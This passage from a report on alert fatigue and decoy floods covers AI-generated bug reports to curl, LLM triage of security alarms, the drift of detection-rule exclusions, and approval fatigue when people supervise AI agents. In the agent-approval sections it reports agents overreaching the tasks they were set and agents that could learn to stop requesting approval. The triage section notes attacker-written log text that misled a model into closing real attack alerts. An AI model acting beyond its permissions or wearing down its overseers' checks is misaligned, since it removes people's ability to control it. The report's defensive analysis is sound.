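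Stenberg tried several ways of stopping them, according to LWN, a news site about free software. A form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, after which people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day, and naming them in public helped only a little. Reporters hoping for a large reward also labelled every report critical, which made the labels useless for deciding what to read first.

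The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it said that payment gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Some of the reporters were therefore dishonest, but they wanted money and gained nothing from exhausting the maintainers. Removing the reward can discourage such reporters, but it would not discourage an attacker whose aim is to keep the team busy.

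In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that the invented reports had stopped being a problem since the project changed its reporting system in March. The end of the bounty may have helped, but AI tools were also getting better at finding real flaws, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. About 15% to 16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, the same share as before the AI reports began, and many more of the rest identified an ordinary bug.

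The workload still grew. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in *26th May 2026* (2026), an entry on Simon Willison's blog. In October the team received about ten reports a day over one weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (24 October 2026).

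According to Stenberg's slides, each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer. If each took half a working day, ten a day would occupy five people full-time. Curl's problem had changed from decoys to saturation. Better precision had not eased the team's workload, because the number of reports also rose, and a convincing report about a minor bug takes longer to settle than an obviously fabricated one.

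People who dislike AI have advised the curl team to ignore such reports. Stenberg replies in *ignore the slop* (2026) that most of the reports are now accurate, though too wordy, and that leaving real flaws unfixed would harm curl's users. A throttle that discarded surplus reports would also leave real flaws unfixed.

Since 26 October, the team has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them, and has kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of past submissions were below the serious level. The risk is that somebody mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one and publishes it. The team also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time. Unlike a single token bucket shared by everyone, this limit stops one prolific contributor from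 crowding out the others, although an attacker with many accounts could get round it.

Some of the load now comes from scans that maintainers request. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an example. In late October, curl joined a service in which the AI company Anthropic scans free software for security flaws. On 5 November, the service sent the team a single email listing 45 possible vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs. It rated 44 of the vulnerabilities low and one medium. Stenberg points out that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people would probably have found the same flaws and reported them one by one.

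When Stenberg asked on social media in April, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend as curl. A developer of HAProxy, which distributes web traffic between servers, replied that much of this was a backlog of old bugs and that reports might fall once the team had cleared it. A team can run out of real flaws to fix, at least until programmers write new ones. But a project facing a deliberate flood could not expect to clear it by working harder, because attackers can keep inventing flaws.

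Stenberg worries about a more immediate danger, that attackers could benefit from the flood of reports without sending any. They can use the same tools to find the same flaws, and may exploit them before overworked maintainers write fixes and users install them.

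## Automatic triage by machine learning and language models

AI tools have lengthened curl's queue, but similar software can also read alarms. An automatic triage system sorts alarms before a person sees them, and some systems close the harmless ones themselves. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep up with their alarms, and adds that many organisations never investigate nearly half of theirs. Even a system that makes mistakes may be better than leaving those alarms unread.

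### What the system does and what a person decides

Two kinds of software triage alarms automatically. A learned classifier trains on alarms that people have labelled, then gives each new alarm a label or a score. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reads the alarm as text and can search for more information.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a language-model assistant that researchers built to do the routine part of their job while working as entry-level analysts in a university's SOC. In one case, the input was a ticket reporting that a computer on the network had contacted an address linked to malware. The assistant found the connection in the network records and looked up the domain in a public database, where 17 of 95 security products flagged it. It then traced the connection to a device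 and its owner, and wrote a report with a verdict, the evidence and recommended actions. An analyst reads each report and either accepts it or tells the assistant what to check next.

A person still decides every case under this arrangement, which limits the time it can save. Systems that close alarms themselves can save far more, but if one mistakenly closes the alarm for a real attack, a person may never review it.

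### Eight real tickets

Banstola and colleagues handled eight real tickets twice each, once by hand and once with the assistant. Total time fell from 105 minutes to 68, or by 36%, though they report an average of about 40%. Whichever method came second had an advantage, because the researcher already knew the ticket. The assistant appeared to save 56% when it came second and only 4% when it came first. First attempts averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the assistant, but on different tickets. The researchers had also built the assistant, so the saving for an ordinary analyst is uncertain.

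On another ticket, an alarm reported a possible attack on a web server's database, and the assistant wrongly recommended isolating the server. It had relied on the alarm's label and the poor reputation of the sender's address. When the analyst told it to look at the actual traffic, it found a request for an ordinary image whose file name contained "Reverse(1)", which resembled a database command. Analysts will miss such mistakes unless they check every report that closely, which reduces the time the assistant saves them.

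### Tests with known answers

Larger tests use alarms from laboratories or recordings, where researchers know which ones came from attacks. The results vary enormously.

*Possibilities and limitations of using large language models (LLMs) for alert classification* (Rieger, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 178 laboratory alarms, with a short instruction and no chance to search for more information. Some models missed few attacks but flagged most harmless alarms, and others did the reverse. A simple statistical classifier had the best balance, with a hit rate of 89% and a false-alarm rate of 14%, but it had the advantage of training on alarms from the same laboratory. The language models had no such examples, and most were older ones such as GPT-4o.

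The models were worse at ranking alarms. When GPT-4o rated an alarm high or critical, it was right only 27% of the time. Olmo 3 found all 30 urgent alarms, but it also rated 83% of the less urgent ones as urgent. Such a ranking would do little to help a team that handles the highest-ranked alarms first.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports much better results for newer models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks in a set of 100 alarms and wrongly flagged four of the 50 harmless ones, and GPT-5 did slightly better. But half of the alarms in this set were real attacks, a much higher share than a working analyst could expect.

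The most informative test examines how a model investigates alarms. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026) replayed four days of recorded activity that included a multi-stage attack. They gave GPT-4.1 a sample of 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from the attack, and let it search the surrounding records. They tried five common ways of organising the investigation, from a quick single pass to having the model review its own answer.

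| Test | Alarms | Attack alarms missed | Harmless alarms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 100 | 0% | 8% |
| Eight models, Rieger and colleagues | 178 | 4–44% | 11–91% |
| Five common methods, Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 | 40–70% | up to 7% |
| Redesigned system, Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 | 3% | 1% |

The five methods often failed because the model treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With one method, it dismissed 99% of attack alarms when none of its searches found records, but only 30% when at least one did. Self-review made the results worse, with one reviewing method correcting 25 wrong verdicts but changing 132 correct ones to wrong.

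The redesigned system used the same model but required stronger evidence to close an alarm than to escalate it. One component gathered evidence and proposed a verdict, another challenged the proposal without access to the reasoning behind it, and a third decided. On a subset of 300 alarms, the first component alone caught as many attacks as the whole system, so the other two mainly reduced false alarms.

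GPT-4.1 missed 30% of attacks in the laboratory test, at least 40% with the five common methods and 3% in the redesigned system. The first test used different alarms from the other two, but the procedure clearly matters a lot, so a poor result with one procedure is weak evidence of what a model can do with a better one.

The 3% figure also calls for caution, because all but five of the attack alarms came from scans of web servers for weaknesses, an early stage of an attack. The redesigned system missed four of the other five. In a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, it missed only one attack alarm in about 20.

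Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company and counted whole attacks instead of alarms. A language model that read alarms from other detectors removed 90% of the false ones but also closed 31% to 44% of the attacks that reached it. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alarms straight to analysts, and let the model close others only when its confidence was at least 90%.

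With those limits, the whole system found 61% of attacks and raised about six false alarms a day. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks it was allowed to decide on, but it wrongly closed four in a further set of simulations. About 80% of the attacks the system detected went to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, so most of the safety came from not letting the model decide.

### Telling drones from birds

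Air defences and wind farms both need to tell birds from other flying objects, and a small drone can look like a bird at a distance. *BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes cameras that detect birds of prey so that a wind turbine can stop before it hits one. The classifier, trained on 680,000 labelled images, misclassified 1.1% of other objects as birds and missed 0.7% of the birds.

Those figures cover only the objects that an earlier stage found in the picture, about 62% of those present. The cameras follow an object over many frames, so the system has more chances to find it and to correct a mistake. Paragliders from a nearby airfield raised the false-alarm rate significantly because they have a bird's silhouette from some angles. A decoy's designer would deliberately seek this kind of resemblance, which was accidental here.

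*EchoHawk* (2026) describes a classifier that detects drones in one-second sound clips. The paper warns about data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training data and inflates the results. If clips from one recording session appear in both the training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising the session's background noise, and then do worse at a new site. The paper reports hit rates at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Even a 1% rate would mean 36 false alarms an hour from a single microphone if every clip were counted separately.

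No one appears to have published measurements of how well a learned classifier separates armed drones from decoys such as the Gerbera. Armies have good reason to keep such figures secret, since an enemy could use them to improve its decoys.

### How much reading remains

Figures from the Illinois SOC appear to strongly support the claim that AI removes the attention bottleneck. Reading the remaining 13,800 alarms a day would have taken more than 140 analysts. The redesigned system of Tsegai and colleagues costs about 11 cents an alarm, or about $1,500 a day for all 13,800. If it flagged 1.2% of the harmless alarms, as in the test, two analysts could read the 160 or so false alarms left each day.

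That estimate is optimistic because the test treated scans for weaknesses as attacks to escalate. More than a quarter of the Illinois alarms came from failed attempts, and a system that passed these on could still send people thousands of alarms a day.

At a base rate of one successful attack per 10,000 alarms, roughly the share in Illinois, the analysts would find one or two real alarms among the 160 false ones. They would have time to read them all, but more than 99% would still be false, so the cry-wolf problem would remain.

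Growth in the organisation being defended can also cancel out the saving from automatic triage. Canale measured the share of attacks a defence detects when limited to ten false alarms a day. That share halved when the simulated company grew tenfold. Computing for the detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so the limit was the number of alerts people could read.

### Too few attacks to learn from

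Training a classifier requires examples of attacks, which are rare. Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, obtained 24.5 million alarms produced by an educational institution's network in five weeks. None came from a real incident, so they replayed ten recorded attacks, which added 616 alarms.

This lopsidedness is known as label imbalance. To measure its effect, the researchers removed alarms in different ways, producing data sets that differed in imbalance, size and variety. They then tested DeepCASE, a program that judges each alarm by the alarms that preceded it on the same machine. Imbalance had the largest effect, more than 20 times that of the next factor. One reason is that very common alarms can push the relevant ones out of the recent history the program examines. The researchers could not fully separate this imbalance from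 a related one, in which a few types of alarm outnumber all the others.

New types of attack are even harder to detect because the training data contain no examples of them. Canale tuned the detection rules on sixteen types of attack, then wrote ten new ones. The complete system found 17% of the new types.

Switching off the noisiest rules helped DeepCASE considerably by removing 99.6% of the irrelevant alarms. This reduced the imbalance and spared the analysts most of their reading without any AI. But a disabled rule detects nothing, so teams often prefer to keep the rule and add an exclusion to it.

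### Exclusions that outlast the noise

In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied what happens to exclusions after they are added. Companies keep their detection rules secret, so the researchers used SigmaHQ, a public collection of about 3,100 rules that many security products and teams draw on. Its history includes every change since December 2016.

One SigmaHQ rule raises an alarm when somebody deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks in Windows, including those of the antivirus program Defender. Defender's upgrades also remove and restore these tasks, so each upgrade set off the alarm. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for changes made by a machine's own account. The exclusion was sensible, but nothing in the rule or the collection indicates when to reconsider it.

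The researchers compared successive versions of each rule, 8,234 revisions in all. They counted an exclusion as added when the rule's list of exclusions grew but the rule did not start to detect anything new. By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, or 5.4 additions for every withdrawal. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended with more than they started with and 37 with fewer.

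| Time since the exclusion was added | Exclusions still in force |
|---|---|
| One month | 96.6% |
| Six months | 93.3% |
| One year | 89.9% |
| Three years | 86.7% |

These figures come from a survival analysis, the method doctors use to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. It allows for exclusions too recent for the researchers to follow for three years. The true shares may be higher, because the test sometimes recorded the withdrawal of one exclusion as that of another in the same rule.

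The average rule had fewer than 0.1 exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026, so a larger collection of rules does not explain the growth in exclusions. Early adjustment of new rules does not fully explain it either, since the typical rule was already 16 months old when it received an exclusion.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that exclusions last because people usually review rules in response to alarms. An exclusion stops the alarms that would have prompted a review, while the rest of the rule keeps working and looks healthy. The timing of withdrawals fits this explanation, because half came within six months and three-quarters within a year, when somebody probably still remembered the change.

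Maintainers also did not seem to prioritize the riskiest exclusions. Exclusions lasted about equally long whether or not their rule was the only one in the collection that detected a particular attack technique. But only 71 exclusions were in rules that were the sole detector of a technique, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

Another rule shows how temporary exclusions become permanent. It watches for programs that load a Windows component for managing backup copies, as ransomware often does before it encrypts a victim's files. Backup software loads the component too. Over the years maintainers added 27 exclusions to the rule. In April 2026, 24 of them were still there, and maintainers had only reworded the other three.

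In October 2022 the maintainers excluded every program in the two standard Program Files folders. Users were told in a comment to exclude only the specific programs they knew to be safe instead. The general exclusion was unchanged three and a half years later.

An exclusion is most dangerous when an attacker can easily meet its conditions. The researchers examined 5,336 exclusions that named a file or its location. A program with no special privileges could meet 64.1% of them, usually just by using the right file name. Another 33.0% required permission to write to a protected system folder, which an attacker would first have to obtain. Similarly, a decoy can imitate a warhead's brightness more easily than its mass.

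The researchers would start a review with the 12.3% that are open to any program and cover a whole folder or a general pattern. They would leave alone the 18.4% that name one specific file in a protected place.

The study can't show how many of these exclusions are mistakes. An excluded program may be harmless, another rule may catch the same attack, or a company may have changed its own copy of the rule. The researchers observed no attacks. Their counting method was also imperfect. One person checked 120 revisions by hand and found that 83% of the additions the method had identified were genuine, but could not decide about 27 revisions. Still, errors of this size would not explain a ratio of more than five to one.

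Through the same process, a deliberate flood of false alarms could do damage long after it ended. A team that receives thousands of false alarms in an afternoon may silence them with an exclusion, which is likely to stay in place for years unless it has an expiry date. The attacker could then use the excluded method without setting off that alarm. The study presents no evidence that anyone has done this.

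### The same mistake in every copy

An organisation that copies a SigmaHQ rule also copies its exclusions, even if it never ran the software that caused the noise. Mistakes in a widely used triage model spread in the same way, because copies of one model tend to overlook the same alarms, while two analysts may overlook different ones.

Repeating an investigation with the same model helps less than it would if the errors were independent. Tsegai and colleagues ran three investigations of each alarm and took a majority vote, but this still missed 54% of the attack alarms, more than a single quick pass did. All five of the methods they tested missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alarms, compared with about nine expected if the methods' errors had been unrelated.

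Some of that overlap must come from alarms that are hard for anyone to judge. The methods did differ enough to be useful together, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of them. But a team that read everything any method escalated would also have to read 143 harmless alarms. All five methods used GPT-4.1, so a mixture of models might do better.

Shared mistakes matter more when an attacker is looking for them. An attacker can test decoys and real attacks on a private copy of a public model, much as attackers could with Snort's public rules. Logs may also contain text that the attacker wrote, and in Canale's simulation such text led the model to close more alerts about real attacks.

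### A flood can also use up computing time

Each running copy of a triage model can investigate only so many alarms in an hour, even though it does not get tired. In air-defence terms, each copy is a channel. The redesigned system of Tsegai and colleagues takes 12.7 seconds and costs 11 cents per alarm. The 80-second flood used to test alert throttling produced 300,299 alarms, which would take a single copy 44 days to investigate one by one. Running more copies would shorten that time, but the total cost would still be about $33,000.

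GPT-4o mini, the cheapest model that Rieger and colleagues tested, would process the same flood of alarms for about $14. But it wrongly flagged 73% of harmless alarms in their test, so it could pass on more than 200,000 alarms from the flood. Grouping or throttling the alarms first would help both models, though it could also hide a real attack.

Careful investigation also makes decoys more effective in one respect, because a decoy that the system correctly dismisses usually takes more searches than a real attack. The redesigned system requires stronger evidence to close an alarm than to escalate it, which is a sound way to avoid missing attacks. As a result, it runs 4.8 searches on average before closing an alarm and 2.3 before escalating one. Newer models will make each search less expensive, but a decoy already costs the attacker almost nothing.

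### When people accept the machine's verdict

Many organisations plan to have a person check the system's conclusions, but the check adds little if that person nearly always agrees. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Patriot crews showed this bias when they trusted the automatic mode without question.

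In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with advice from an AI system. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and good advice corrected a mistake in another 29. The rate among cases with wrong advice must have been higher than 7%, because the 560 assessments include cases where the advice was right. Under time pressure, the experts did not follow wrong advice more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

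*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. The strongest effects came mainly from paid online participants doing unfamiliar tasks, who had little reason to check the advice. Experts doing tasks similar to their own work showed much less bias. Security analysts are experts, so they may also be less prone to it, but few of these experiments gave people hundreds of verdicts to check in a day.

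### Approval requests from AI agents

People who supervise AI agents can face a similar stream of permission requests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running commands. Many agents ask permission before each risky step. Like alarms, these requests need a person's judgement and are almost always harmless.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, since a careful user would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe. Anthropic accepts that most are probably routine but suspects that approval has become a habit.

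The software site Hyrax reports results from Anthropic in which testers faced a disguised dangerous command 1,053 times and blocked it 143 times (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline during a session.

People caught only 17% of dangerous commands while they were still fresh, so fatigue can't be the main problem, even though the later fall to 5% looks like fatigue. People often can't tell from the request what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble that agents caused with users' files. In 31 of them, the request showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code the file contains run. In 80 reports,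 the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

Anthropic used its results to justify making the classifier the default, and it benefits when its agent can work longer without interruption. A separate experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), also found many wrong approvals, though fewer. People who had to approve each step accepted 40% of the actions that went beyond the task they had set (96 of 238). Those actions may have been easier to recognise than commands that testers had disguised. Among the first 94 participants, letting people write their own permission rules in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about every step.

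*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person for approval more often can make an agent less safe. A person may read each request when there are only five, but approve a malicious one by reflex after approving 300 harmless ones. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before starting work. Hyrax takes this as a sign that people read plans more carefully than individual requests. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rates for plans and individual requests don't measure the same thing.

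Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have switched from checking each step in advance to monitoring the whole task.

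Some designers want agents to learn from past approvals which requests they can stop making. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping the review when they were short of time, so their approvals did not always mean that they trusted the agent. A system that learned from those approvals could turn a few hurried clicks into a standing permission, and the agent would then stop making the requests that might have led someone to withdraw it.

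## Designing monitoring systems that resist distraction

Extra capacity, such as cheap interceptor drones or software that reads alarms, helps against overload, but an attacker whose decoys cost almost nothing can usually fill it. Designers therefore also need ways to make a flood of decoys harder to send, keep it from hiding a real attack, and help people decide well while it lasts.

### Limits on each source

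One defence against saturation is to give each sender a quota, so that no single sender can use up all the reviewers' time. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced such a limit in October 2026.

arXiv's monthly submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that the September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, few people could write papers fast enough to be a burden, and the volunteer moderators dealt with those few individually. On 1 October, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

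Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed growth a little, though one month is too short to tell.

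A quota for each source does not limit the total. Twenty thousand people sending two papers each would still produce 40,000. If most of the growth comes from many people who each send one more paper, a quota will hardly affect it. Quotas work best when a few sources produce most of the load, as when one patient's monitor in San Francisco produced 45% of the heart-rhythm alarms that the nurses examined.

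Senders can also get round a quota by spreading their submissions across several identities. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all of its authors, and expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. An attacker can do the same with extra accounts or network addresses. A quota therefore works only to the extent that new identities are hard to obtain, and they have to be as hard to fake as a warhead's mass.

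Limits also delay busy legitimate senders. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap ties the pace of science to its moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing, and notes that even rejected papers count towards it. In a security centre, a strict quota could be dangerous because the busiest source may be the machine an intruder has taken over. The hijacked server in Illinois set off 1,101 alarms in one morning.

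Merging related alarms avoids that danger by giving a busy source fewer entries in the queue without ignoring it. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen and Zambon, 2025) recommends that a rule raise at most one alarm per source and destination pair within a set period. Analysts can check the ordinary traffic records to see how often the event happened. An attack from a different address still raises its own alarm, but a flood from 5,000 addresses would produce at least 5,000 entries.

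### Detection rules that make less work

A team can also prevent many false alarms by writing better detection rules. Teuwen and Zambon studied the rules at a commercial security centre, using data from two of its customers. Over 390 days the rules raised about 30 million alarms, and the centre reported 42 incidents. About 80% of the rules that raised any alarms raised fewer than one a day, so a small minority of the rules caused most of the work.

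The researchers examined 54 noisy rules and drew up six principles. Four of them reduce noise:

- Detect the malicious act itself instead of something that often accompanies it.
- Raise an alarm only if the act succeeded.
- Limit repeated alarms.
- Add exceptions for harmless software known to trigger the rule.

The other two help a rule catch variations of an attack by matching the features that stay the same and looking for them in more than one position.

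For example, one rule raised an alarm whenever somebody requested the administrator page for ColdFusion, a product for building websites. Most of its false alarms came from requests to servers that did not run ColdFusion. The improved version waits for the server's reply and raises an alarm only if the server grants access.

Such a rule is also harder to trigger on purpose. A program like Stick could trigger the old version with a harmless request, but it could trigger the new one only if a server on the defended network replied as a vulnerable server would.

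To estimate how much each principle helps, Teuwen and Zambon compared 182 rules that detected similar attacks in different ways.

| Design choice | Rules compared | Effect on unnecessary alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack itself | Attacks on public-facing software | 78% fewer |
| Detect only successful attacks | Log4j, a widely used program with a serious flaw | 36% fewer |
| Limit repeated alarms | Log4j | 99% fewer |
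| Add exceptions | Two groups | No significant effect |
| Match more general features | Three of the six groups | Significantly more |

Those two estimates are unreliable because they are based on only nine Log4j rules. The last row shows the drawback of trying to catch variations, since a more general rule also matches more harmless traffic.

A live trial gives stronger evidence. A senior analyst rewrote some of the noisiest rules, and the centre ran the old and new versions for 27 days. The new versions raised 167,245 fewer alarms, a 98% reduction, from about 6,300 a day to somewhat over 100.

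The evidence that the new rules catch as many attacks is weaker. On a public set of recorded attacks, they detected every type that the old rules did except a failed attempt to guess passwords. They also ignored scans that found nothing open. The live trial did not measure missed attacks. Ignoring failed attempts can deprive a team of an early warning, so Teuwen and Zambon would still report them when they target a flaw that is new or especially dangerous. Some sensors capture only the request or can't read encrypted traffic, so they can't determine whether an attack succeeded.

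Exceptions tend to outlast the noise that prompted them, as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found in SigmaHQ. One remedy is to give each exception an expiry date, after which it stops working unless somebody renews it.

Expiry dates on exceptions would at least force the review that exceptions tend to prevent, though nobody appears to have published a test of them. But when an exception expires, the old noise returns, and a team facing hundreds of renewals at once may approve them all without looking. Staggering the dates would help, as would showing the reviewer how many events each exception has hidden since the last review.

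The rules themselves should not expire in the same way. Ten of the 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years, and one of those rules was more than nine years old. A 2014 rule for the Zeus botnet created hardly any work and caught a different infection that behaved similarly.

### Random checks

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, warns that reading only the alarms with the highest severity scores leaves blind spots that skilled attackers can use. Tong and colleagues add that the designers of earlier ranking methods had not considered an attacker who adapts to the ranking.

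A team can cover these blind spots by spending part of its time on alarms chosen at random. Suppose it receives 10,000 alarms a day, of which 10 are real, and can read 500. If an attacker has learned how the ranking works and keeps all 10 real alarms out of the top 500, a team that reads only the top 500 will never find one.

If the team instead reads the top 400 and picks 100 of the other 9,600 at random, each real alarm has a chance of 100/9,600, or about 1%, of being among them. The chance of finding at least one of the ten in a day is

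1 − (1 − 100/9,600)¹⁰ ≈ 10%

If the attack produces ten such alarms every day, the chance over 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

| Read from the top | Read at random | Chance of finding a real alarm in one day | Chance over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 450 | 50 | 5% | 79% |
| 400 | 100 | 10% | 96% |
| 250 | 250 | 23% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 500 | 40% | over 99.9% |

The first hundred random checks therefore give most of the benefit against a month-long intrusion, but they do very little against an attack that is over in a day. An intruder who steals a database in one night has a 90% chance of going unnoticed. A missile crew facing a salvo also doesn't get the repeated attempts that make random checks effective over a month.

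Spending some of the review time on random checks means finding fewer real alarms on days when the ranking works. If eight of the ten real alarms are spread evenly through the top 500, reading only the top 400 finds 6.4 of them on average instead of eight, and the random checks make up almost none of the difference. The loss is smaller if the ranking puts most real alarms near the very top.

Random checks also help the team estimate how many real alarms the ranking misses. Over 30 days the team would read 3,000 alarms at random and find about three real ones, which suggests that around ten a day are going unread. Without this sample, a team whose ranking has failed would see only a queue with no attacks in it. The team can use the same method to check alarms that software has closed or an exception has hidden, if they are still stored.

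An attacker who can't predict which alarms the team will check can still make the team less likely to find a real one. Adding 90,000 false alarms would cut the chance of finding a real alarm over 30 days from 96% to about 26%. An attack that sets off only one alarm a day instead of ten would have the same effect. If the false alarms come from a few sources, the team can choose a source at random and then choose one of its alarms, so that a source with 50,000 alarms is no more likely to be chosen than a source with five.

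The figures also hold only if analysts recognise every real alarm they open. If they dismiss three in ten real alarms, the chance of detection within 30 days falls from 96% to about 89%. Tong and colleagues' simulations support varying which alarms a team reads, but the simulations did not include human analysts.

### Displays that show conflicting evidence

Noticing the right alarm does not help if the operator misjudges it. The crew of the USS Vincennes had evidence that Iran Air Flight 655 was an airliner, including its civilian IFF reply and its climb, but the ship's displays did not show this evidence together.

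After the shootdown, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers built a prototype display that plotted changes in each aircraft's altitude and distance. The display also listed the evidence for and against the current identification of an aircraft, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to explain away the contrary evidence. A crew that believed it was facing an F-14 would have seen the evidence against that identification before deciding whether to fire.

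The researchers tested the prototype with naval officers in simulated scenarios. Simulations can show whether officers use the contrary evidence, but not how many real shootdowns the display would prevent. The display would also need correct data. If the Vincennes crew were looking at the wrong track, a better display would have clearly shown the wrong aircraft descending. On the Gettysburg, the display would have listed the missing IFF reply as evidence of a threat unless it also showed that the IFF was faulty.

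Security analysts have a similar problem. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) asked five junior analysts to think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts often relied on assumptions and reached a verdict without considering all relevant evidence.

The researchers then built a tool that collects four kinds of information for each alarm: whether it concerns something the centre is supposed to protect, what related alarms there are, how the affected machine normally behaves, and whether an attack took place and succeeded. Four other analysts who tried it gathered more of the relevant evidence about real attacks in fewer steps.

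This trial covered only 36 investigations, and the tool does not specifically highlight contradictions. In earlier work by the same group, following a similar procedure raised the odds of a correct verdict by 167%. With that increase, an analyst who is normally right 60% of the time would be right about 80% of the time.

Weighing contrary evidence takes time, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute. An attacker could also exploit a display that shows contrary evidence by adding misleading evidence to a real attack. For instance, a hostile aircraft could follow a civilian route to make the crew hesitate. The display can make this harder by giving more weight to evidence that is difficult to fake.

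### Planted threats

People find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare. One remedy is to make threats less rare by planting harmless ones.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an exam before they go back to work.

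*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a T or an O among similar letters, and each target appeared in a tenth of the ordinary images. In one part of each experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images, each containing a target. In the last experiment, 80% of these planted images showed one letter and 20% showed the other.

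| Target | Found without planted images | Found with planted images |
|---|---|---|
| The letter planted more often | 70.5% | 78.9% |
| The letter planted less often | 66.9% | 69.9% (not a significant rise) |

These percentages cover only the ordinary images. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students weren't simply answering "present" more often. Telling them whether they had found a planted target helped somewhat, but the letter planted more often became easier to find even without feedback.

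In another experiment, all the planted images showed the same letter, and the students became no better at finding the other one. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, which may explain the result. An attacker would therefore benefit from choosing a weapon unlike anything in the test library, so the library needs to be varied and secret. Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could plant enough images to cover every kind of threat, although images of many different weapons might help screeners look for weapons in general.

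Planted threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 test images. Of these images, 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible situation. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse where nobody would try to hide it. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags.

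Screeners at that airport found 88% of the threats planted by software. This may overstate the share of real weapons they would find, since a smuggler would hide a weapon more carefully. Screeners may also learn to look for flaws in the planted threats instead of looking for weapons.

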